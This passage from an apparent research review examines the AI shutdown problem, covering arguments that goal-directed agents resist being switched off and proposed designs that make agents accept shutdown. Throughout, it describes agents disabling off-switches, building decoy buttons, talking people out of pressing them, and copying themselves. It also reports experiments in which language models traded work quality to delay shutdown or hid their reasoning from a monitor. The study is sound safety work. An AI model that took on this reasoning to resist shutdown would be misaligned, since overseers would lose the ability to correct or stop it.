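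The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that fetches coffee, in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). A sufficiently intelligent robot will understand that it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so it will treat disabling the off-switch as part of its task. Russell expects this of a machine with "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer stresses the "more or less" because a machine whose objective was to be switched off would be an exception. Omohundro allows for the same exception in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), but calls such goals perverse and irrelevant to most real systems.

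The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in general form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the first he discusses. Applied to a stop, the argument runs:

1. An agent has a goal that it can advance by acting in the future.
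2. If someone stops the agent, it can't take those actions.
3. So, for a wide range of goals, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
4. An agent that plans well will take this into account, and it may be able to affect whether anyone stops it.
5. Such an agent will therefore tend to avoid being stopped.

None of these steps requires the agent to value survival for its own sake. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, noting that most people have good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. He also pointed out that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. The warehouse planner might readily accept the supervisor's shutdown command if it had already started a second copy elsewhere.

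The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2025) observes that being a billionaire would help with many of a person's aims, but trying to become one may not be worth the time or the risk of failure. Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices would be rational. The agent would lean towards options that left more choices open later and towards keeping its present desires, but the odds that it would choose to promote its own survival are no better than even.

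Developers choose an agent's goals to get particular jobs done, and most jobs take time. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, uses this to avoid the question of how goals are distributed. If a goal takes an hour of work, a shutdown after ten minutes sets it back, however unusual the goal. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

### Agents with more than one goal

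The philosopher David Thorstad replied to several of these arguments in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026). Thorstad's question is narrower than Thornley's. He asks whether it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop on request when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. The dispute is over whether that gives much reason to expect resistance when the stakes are so high.

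His objection to the instrumental argument is that agents may have several goals. The coffee robot might also give weight to respecting people's wishes. Disabling the switch would help it get the coffee but conflict with those wishes, so its choice depends on how much weight each goal has, which the five steps don't specify. The argument is even harder to extend to catastrophe, which would also frustrate a great many ordinary goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent would have to regard disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown.

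Clark's argument gives defenders a partial answer. Suppose an agent's goal is the total welfare of a million people, five of whom can shut it down. The goal rules out killing everyone but still allows the agent to keep the five from ever using their power. Even if the five lost all their welfare, the total would fall by only five parts in a million. If the agent expected to add more welfare than that by working without interruption, interfering would raise the expected total. This calculation assumes that only the five are harmed and that the agent sees no benefit in having people correct it.

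This works against an agent that cares about people's welfare, but not against one that cares about their wishes, because sidelining the five would violate those wishes. Thorstad mentions both kinds of goal, and the second gives more protection.

### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley models what an agent will do if it prefers running to being stopped, or the reverse, without addressing which goals agents have. The agent faces a shutdown button and has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability *g*. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it keeps running.

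Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and being stopped is worth 4. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5. Prevention cuts that to 0.1. The expected values are:

Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

The agent gains 2.4 by interfering, so it will accept any loss up to 2.4 to do so. In general the gain is (*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*), where *U* is the value of running and *P* the value of being stopped. If being stopped were worth 10 and running 4, the agent would have a similar reason to get the button pressed. Both incentives disappear only if the two values are equal.

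Thornley's First Theorem reaches the same conclusion without putting numbers on the outcomes. It covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and would be indifferent between two histories that differed only in whether it had tried.
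- If it regards two outcomes as equally good, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

An agent like this will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers running, and Cause if it prefers being stopped. Most of the conditions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless in a warehouse. The third condition looks like the best one to give up, since developers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering.

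The First Theorem also leaves out the time and computing power that interference takes, and the chance that people notice it. Suppose that in the example they catch the attempt with probability *c* and then always press the button. Interfering is now worth 9.4(1 − *c*) + 4*c*, which is more than 7 as long as *c* is below about 0.44. If getting caught also led to retraining, so that the outcome was worth 0 instead of 4 by the agent's present goal, the limit would fall to about 0.26.

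### Why better agents may interfere more

Thornley's First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about being stopped, but the Second Theorem shows why it is hard to make such an agent useful.

Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might discover zero to five facts before an early shutdown, or zero to five before a late one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in each case. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one. Because it prefers three facts to two when shutdown is late, it must also prefer three facts with a late shutdown to three with an early one. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of early and late outcomes. In some of these pairs it will prefer the early shutdown,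 which gives it a reason to cause a press of the shutdown button instead of preventing one.

The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or rates them equal. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the same difficulty in terms of what the agent will spend resources on. People want an agent that spends nothing to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but does spend resources to get better results whether or not it is pressed. An agent with complete preferences can't do both across enough outcomes. Some proposed designs therefore deliberately make the agent's preferences incomplete.

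The Third Theorem concerns what a patient agent will give up to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, which seems a modest amount of patience for a useful agent. Suppose too that it doesn't care whether a day without discoveries comes before a shutdown. Then finding 50 facts today and shutting down immediately is no better than finding 50 today and none tomorrow, then shutting down. The agent prefers finding none today and 101 tomorrow to either. So it will give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding 101 tomorrow, and it can use the resources that would have gone into finding those 50 to interfere with the button.

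The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with its stop. Developers could make an agent less patient, but that would also make it less useful for long projects. They therefore have less reason to hope that the sacrifices involved will deter agents from interfering, although the theorem covers only some choices and does not show how often those choices arise.

### What a request to stop tells the agent

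In Thornley's model, the agent decides what to do about the shutdown button without first being asked to stop. Thorstad adds a request to stop before that decision. People who ask for a shutdown usually have a reason, so the request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous.

In the earlier example, suppose running is still worth 10 if all is well, but −90 if it leads to a disaster, and let *q* be the chance of disaster once someone has asked the agent to stop. Running is then worth 10 − 100*q*. Being stopped is worth 4, so the agent prefers to stop if *q* is above 0.06. Such an agent could meet all six of Thornley's conditions and still shut down. It might press the button itself. Thornley's version of the problem forbids the agent from pressing the button, but Thorstad drops this part of the requirement because he sees no general reason to object when a dangerous agent causes its own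 shutdown.

A request to stop may also undermine the third condition, that the agent doesn't mind interfering as such. On a walk, Thorstad's dog picks up something he wants to eat, but he drops it when told to. An agent that gave weight to people's wishes would likewise distinguish between preventing a button press and preventing one after someone had asked the agent to stop.

Defenders can object that the arithmetic counts the disaster as a loss to the agent. If the warehouse planner counts only completed orders, a warning that a robot may crush someone doesn't change the value of continuing to run unless the accident would hold up orders. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on the agent giving weight to the harm that the request is evidence of.

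The agent must also regard the request as good evidence. If only one request in fifty came before a real disaster, *q* would be 0.02, running would be worth 8, and the agent would still prefer to keep running. Many needless stops at a site would therefore give even a well-meaning agent reason to discount the next request. Clark's argument is about agents that give this evidence no weight, because they treat both their goal and their own competence as settled. Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse for an agent uncertain of its objective, if people's decisions to intervene are sound enough.

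Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. First, the dislike might be too narrow. An agent punished for blocking access to the button could still make a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block it. Second, the dislike might be too weak. It could hold throughout training but give way when the agent met a much bigger opportunity than any it had seen before.

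Thorstad answers that developers need a special aversion to interfering only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Building an agent that won't do this is much easier than building one that always does what people want. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, he writes, but "he will not eat me". The comparison is less reassuring about smaller harms, since a dog that won't eat its owner may still run off with the lead.

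### Goals that fit the training record

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied agents that earn the highest possible reward. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to agents that choose less than perfectly, as long as a change of objective can redirect them. Both results are about most possible objectives, but an agent's goals are shaped by training, and neither result shows which goals a particular training process would tend to produce.

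In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) narrowed the count to training-compatible goals. A goal is training-compatible if everything the agent does in training is the best way to pursue it. Several goals can be compatible with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

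Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down for good and the others lead to states it never visited in training, some of which it can revisit again and again. Their proof relies mainly on swapping rewards. Suppose that under one goal, shutdown earns a single reward of 5, and each visit to a certain room earns 1. The agent can reach the room as soon as it could shut down, and can return every fifth step. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the visits are worth about 2.4 in total, so the agent prefers shutdown. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and the visits about 12, so the agent keeps running.

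Both goals fit the training record, because training never included either state. If there are *n* rooms of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour continuing. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar turn the 90% into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They call this a simplification and ask for research on how realistic it is. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that it gives enough weight to later rewards, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. Their model has no negative rewards, so carrying on can't lower the agent's total reward, whatever people have asked it to do.

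Thorstad concentrates on the assumption of equal likelihood. He asks the reader to imagine finding an unattended pet albino snake. The reader could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Most people would walk away, and listing more options doesn't make that less likely, because they have learned in general not to steal. Today's AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model may have learned from other requests that it should honour a request to shut down.

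The result depends heavily on how likely training is to produce each goal, which can't be determined by counting goals. If a goal that favours shutdown and its nine counterparts that don't are all equally likely, the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. If training makes the goal that favours shutdown 20 times as likely as each of the others, that chance falls to 9 in 29, or about 31%.

Defenders don't need the equal weights, but they still need a reason to think that training favours the wrong goals or fails to separate them from the right ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests one. An agent with misaligned goals might behave as people prefer for as long as it expects them to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. A model that had learned "don't steal when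 someone may be watching" would leave the garden snake alone in every training example, just like a model that had learned not to steal. Training could turn out this way, but this argument is not evidence that it usually does. Experiments on language models bear on that question more directly than either proof.

Thorstad grants that training may include too few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that adding more could improve safety. He objects that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that training doesn't influence the new situation.

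### What the disagreement rests on

Thorstad disputes little of the mathematics. An agent that prefers to keep running, gives no weight to people's wishes and learns nothing from a request to stop will interfere if it gives up little by doing so. The disagreement is about whether training is likely to produce such an agent, and who has to show it. Thorstad wants evidence for the missing assumptions before the theorems are taken to support claims of existential risk. Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't interfere, which requires confidence that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Someone could reasonably accept both demands and conclude that catastrophe is unproven and that the agent is not yet fit to rely on.

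The force of Thorstad's objections also depends on the scale of harm. They are strongest where continuing would be catastrophic, because a request to stop is most urgent then and continuing would set back most goals. They have less force against a planner that sends robots down quiet aisles to avoid being stopped. A machine-safety engineer has to worry about that planner even if the worst it could do is injure one worker.

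The engineer's calculation requires *d*, the chance that the planner disables a working stop, but none of these arguments gives its value. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence but warns that it may predict little about actual behaviour, and expects it to predict more where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent's gain from interfering depends partly on what it can access. In the example with values of 10 and 4, an agent that can cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 gains 2.4 by interfering. If it could only cut the chance to 0.49, it would gain 0.06, and a small loss from interfering would be enough to make it leave the button alone.

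## Designs for an agent that accepts shutdown

One way to lower an agent's gain from interfering with a stop is to limit what it can reach. Another is to change the agent so that it would gain nothing from interfering, even if it could reach the stop button. Researchers have proposed several such designs but have tested most of them only mathematically or in small simulations.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

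In the earlier example, running was worth 10 to the agent and being stopped was worth 4, so it would give up as much as 2.4 to prevent a press. If the designer adds 6 to the value of being stopped, both outcomes are worth 10 and the agent has no reason to give up anything to cause or prevent a press.

A fixed bonus soon becomes wrong, because the value of running changes as the agent works. If the warehouse planner received a batch of easy orders, running might rise to 15 and give it a reason to resist again. Utility indifference, a method from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the bonus to match. Soares and colleagues write the agent's utility as

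*U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button

*U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

where *U*<sub>N</sub> scores the agent's normal work, *U*<sub>S</sub> scores how well it shuts down, and *a* is the action it took beforehand. The compensating term is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

The term *f*(*a*) adds to the agent's score what it would have expected from running, and subtracts what it expects from shutting down. Once somebody presses the button, the agent can no longer change *f*(*a*), so it can improve its score only by shutting down well. Until then, it behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button.

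An agent like this has no reason to block the shutdown button or to keep it working. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command would take some effort, which lowers *U*<sub>N</sub> slightly. If the agent skips that work, the machines will keep moving after a shutdown command, which scores very low on *U*<sub>S</sub>. But *f*(*a*) rises by the same amount and cancels the penalty. The agent therefore won't give up even a little *U*<sub>N</sub> to keep shutdown working, however dangerous the result.

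The agent may also arrange to have itself stopped. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press would be 10, and the agent would receive 10 whichever way the coin lands.

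Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might prevent this. They consider the neglect of the button harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself.

### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. If interruptions cost it reward, it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for ways to prevent this. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change the behaviour it eventually learns.

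Whether an agent qualifies can depend on one term in its learning rule. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 6 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from the yard. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker overrides the robot and sends it back empty, so it earns nothing.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next situation, *s*′. They calculate that value differently:

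- **Q-learning** uses the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for any action the agent could take next.
- **Sarsa** uses *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action that actually came next.

Q-learning continues to value a trip to the yard at 10 because the best action there is still to fetch boxes, whatever the worker then makes the robot do. Sarsa averages the completed trips with the forced returns and arrives at 5, which is less than the 6 for sorting. A robot trained with Sarsa would learn to stay indoors, or if it could block the worker's signal, it might learn to do that instead. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible too with a small change, which is to update its values using the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the worker forced on it.

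Q-learning has this property only if it records the interruption as a forced action. If the worker cut the power and the robot recorded "fetch boxes" followed by no reward, it would learn that fetching leads to little reward. Hudson (2026) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the method needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. A planner built on a language model could learn about both from the robot's manual, even if no one had ever interrupted it.

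### A stop as information about what people want

An agent could also have a reason to welcome a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a particular person but isn't sure what that person wants. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

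Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A person who always judges correctly would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, because the person knows whether the plan is good and the robot doesn't.

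The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This falls below 4 when *e* is more than a third, and the robot then does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Their own model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more generous to the person than a fixed *e*.

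Whether the robot defers depends on its own confidence as well as the person's judgement. If the robot puts the chance of a bad plan at 0.02 instead of 0.2, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so it will wait only if the person's error rate *e* is below about 4%. A robot that is certain of what the person wants defers only to someone who never errs. The robot therefore becomes less willing to be stopped as it learns, and misplaced confidence has the same effect.

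People may also look less reliable to an agent than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers the usual way of collecting preferences for training, in which a person has to say which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the two may choose differently on different days, and an agent that learns from those choices will treat the person as irrational. The paper proposes dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair.

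A more basic objection is that the robot in the game already has the right goal and lacks only the details. Hudson points out that nobody yet knows how to give an AI that goal. A year before the game appeared, Soares and colleagues described an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how to do it. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about which drug to use, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

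### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes training an agent that has no preference about when it stops. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything it does from start to shutdown. A delivery agent, for example, would prefer nine deliveries to seven if both runs lasted an hour, but would have no preference between five deliveries in a short run and nine in a long one.

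Having no preference between the two differs from rating them equally. If the agent rated them equally, adding a tenth delivery to the long run would make it prefer the long run. Here the agent still has no preference, so its preferences are incomplete, and Thornley's Second Theorem doesn't apply to it. In behavioural terms, an agent without a preference picks at random when it can have either.

Thornley proves that such an agent is also neutral if it meets some further conditions. A neutral agent never gives up anything of value just to make one trajectory length more likely than another. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, compare the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. That person would still have reason to use their time well, but not to spend any of it trying to live longer.

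To train this behaviour, Cullen and colleagues put an agent through the same task many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. On attempt *i*, its reward is

*λ*<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × (*c*/*m*)

where *c* is its score, *m* is the best possible score for the trajectory length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths on offer, *a* is how often it has already chosen this length, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, *λ* is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run twice. On its third attempt, perfect work in another long run earns 0.9, while perfect work in a short run earns 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it did before, the best it can do is choose a length at random and then do the work as well as possible.

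Cullen and colleagues first tried this on small grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing each of two lengths equally often. On grids the agents had not seen, those trained to be neutral scored about 0.75 with one algorithm and 0.77 with another, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The neutral agents also collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the conventional ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

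The first results for language models depended partly on the order in which the prompt listed the options. An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shuffled the options and reran the tests on four larger models. Each prompt described a task and let the model choose when to be shut down and how good a job to do. Neutrality about the timing of shutdown rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional training. The models still chose the better piece of work almost every time.

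In a harder test, the models could do worse work in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown. In one example, a model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its summary would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would not write it, because the summary would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. The table gives the percentage of answers in which models made this kind of trade, in this test and in one where it gained them less.

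| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, neutrality training | Low-gain test, conventional training | Low-gain test, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The training contained no choices of this kind, so the drop is evidence that neutrality carries over to new situations. Extra randomness alone can't explain the drop, because two of the models fell below 50% on the low-gain test, and all four still took the offer almost every time it improved their work. But on the main test, every model gave something up to delay its shutdown in about two-thirds or more of its answers. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had told the models to stop.

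### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer long runs to short ones. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always presses the button collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Making the long run more valuable can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large.

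He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should never pay tax because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. They overlook that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, a neutral agent does its best with whatever time it gets but overlooks its ability to get more.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They plan to test Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense. How much usefulness an agent loses by being neutral depends on its job. The warehouse planner would lose little if the supervisor set its hours, but it would have no reason to spend a minute asking for ten more to finish an urgent order.

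Hudson has a different worry, that a neutral agent ignores how likely each possible trajectory length is when it compares two options. It adds up how well it would do at each length, so a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command counts as much as the near certainty of stopping. The agent could accept a slightly worse outcome in the likely case to do slightly better in the very unlikely one.

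### Putting shutdown ahead of everything else

Benavoli and colleagues would give the shutdown instruction strict priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Obeying and delivering nothing therefore ranks above disobeying and delivering a million orders. An ordinary utility function can't guarantee this if the value of the task has no limit, because enough deliveries will outweigh any finite penalty. The agent prefers shutdown if the person has asked for it and prefers to continue if they have told it to carry on, so it has no general reason to seek shutdown.

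Strict priority becomes awkward when the agent is uncertain, because any reduction in the chance of disobeying, however small, outranks any amount of work. The planner might spend its whole shift checking its shutdown code to cut the chance of a failure from one in a million to one in two million. Soares and colleagues also warned of an agent that uses up valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down if asked.

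Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent with five separate scores. In order of importance, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Because each score has a limit, finite weights are enough to make the safety scores outweigh the task. For a single-round version of the off-switch game, he proves that the agent's best policy is always to propose a plan, wait for the person's response and tell them nothing false.

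This holds even if the person has poor judgement, which would have led Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot to bypass the switch. But Nayebi's agent would wait even when acting is worth more. If the person in the earlier example made the wrong choice half the time, waiting would be worth 2 and acting 4. An agent that needs a reply before each action would also be slow.

In practice, an AI would have to learn the five scores from data and would get them slightly wrong. Nayebi shows that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most *Cε*, where *C* depends on the weights and *ε* combines the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. A developer who knew *ε* could use this bound much as an engineer uses a failure rate. But *ε* includes the largest error across every possible history of the game, which no finite set of tests on a real system can establish.

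### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own design starts from the ways simple rewards go wrong. To reach its target, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off to one side disables the requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards accepting one, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger more.

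The corrigibility transformation gives the agent a free option to refuse any request, then scores it as though it had refused, whether or not it did:

reward = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + *δ* if the agent accepts requests

Here *Q* is the agent's predicted performance on the original goal if it takes action *a* and refuses shutdown requests, and *δ* is a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose that, with refusal, going straight to the target is worth 10 and taking a slower detour is worth 8. With a bonus of 1, accepting requests raises these values to 11 and 9, so the agent goes straight and shuts down if asked. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect them by avoiding shutdown.

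Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with the new goal does the same work as it would with the old one until a request arrives. The method can therefore avoid Thorstad's complaint about performance. Unlike the off-switch game, it also applies to almost any goal, including a bad one.

The bonus covers only requests that arrive through channels the designer has chosen. If disabling such a channel left the agent no worse off, it would have no reason to leave the channel alone, so designers need to make tampering at least slightly worse for the agent. The agent also has to predict how well it would do after refusing a request, and if it nearly always accepts, it will gather little evidence about that.

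The transformation worked in Hudson's small grid environments. Hudson also tested the idea on language models by putting it in the prompt, which drastically reduced how often they obscured their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This shows that models can follow such a rule when it is in the prompt, but not that training would instil it.

### Making shutdown the goal

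The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose goal is to be shut down. It would do useful work to earn its shutdown. Conitzer develops this idea into a "shutdown safety valve". The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly without disturbing anything, and its second goal, if it can't do that, is to help people.

Conitzer's design places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple shutdown button just outside it. Any ability that worries the designers should also let the AI leave the inner sandbox. If they fear the AI could gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit. If they fear manipulation, they can let the AI out when it solves puzzles about other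 people's thinking that are easier than manipulating someone. The AI works inside the inner sandbox unless it becomes too capable, in which case it gets out and switches itself off.

Unlike most of the other designs, this one doesn't need a person to notice the danger or be willing to give up a profitable system. Conitzer sets out four conditions under which it would prevent a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
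- Developers test an AI between those two levels before building a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and gives reasons to doubt each one. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or abilities may improve suddenly. An AI that has learned to complete every task it receives might delay its shutdown until it had finished the second goal. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, like a boiler operator who screws down a safety valve that keeps opening. People could also depend on an AI for years before it found the way out and shut down.

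Giving an AI the goal of being shut down can also cause harm. Conitzer notes that the AI could achieve this goal by destroying the world. If it can't reach the button, it might alarm people into pressing it, which Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids.

### What AI companies ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut them down. A model may object openly and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or resist shutdown. Anthropic wants this to hold even if the model's own reasoning leads it to think oversight is a mistake. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, defers only while it calculates that deferring will lead to a better outcome.

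The constitution absolutely forbids the model from making clear and substantial attempts to undermine Anthropic's oversight. In other cases, the model should weigh safety against other considerations and generally put safety first. If the model has strong evidence that its normal overseers have lost control of it, for example because someone has stolen it, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown.

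OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, bars models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. Under its September 2025 edition, a model and its user should also agree on a scope that includes a shutdown timer before the model does extended work with little supervision. When the time is up, the model must end its work, and that of any agents it has started, in an orderly way unless the user confirms a new scope. Cullen and colleagues mention a related proposal to build a time limit into the agent's utility function, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period.

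Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

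All three documents allow some loss of performance, since a model that lets a timer run out or fails a task leaves work undone. They describe the behaviour the companies want, which training then has to produce. None of the proofs described above applies to a model just because its developer has written such a document.

### How the designs compare with a safety function

An engineer assessing a stop would ask what state it leads to, how to test it, and what happens when part of it fails.

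| Design | Safe state | Possible test | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The designer defines it, but the agent won't pay to reach it | Does the agent pay to change the chance of a press? | A wrong estimate in the compensation |
| Safe interruptibility | The person interrupting chooses it | Does training with interruptions lead to the same behaviour? | An agent that learns about stops in some other way |
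| Off-switch game | Simply "off", with a value of zero | Does the agent defer to people who sometimes err? | Overconfidence |
| Same-length preferences | Can be part of what the agent prefers in a short run | How often does it pay to change its run length? | A leftover preference for longer runs |
| Strict priority | Can have its own place in the ranking | Does the agent obey when disobeying would pay well? | An error in a high-ranking score |
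| Corrigibility transformation | Has to be part of the original goal | Does the agent tamper with the request channel? | Tampering that costs nothing |
| Shutdown as the goal | A quick, clean shutdown, which is hard to specify | Does an AI that can reach the button press it? | A dangerous ability that doesn't open the inner sandbox |

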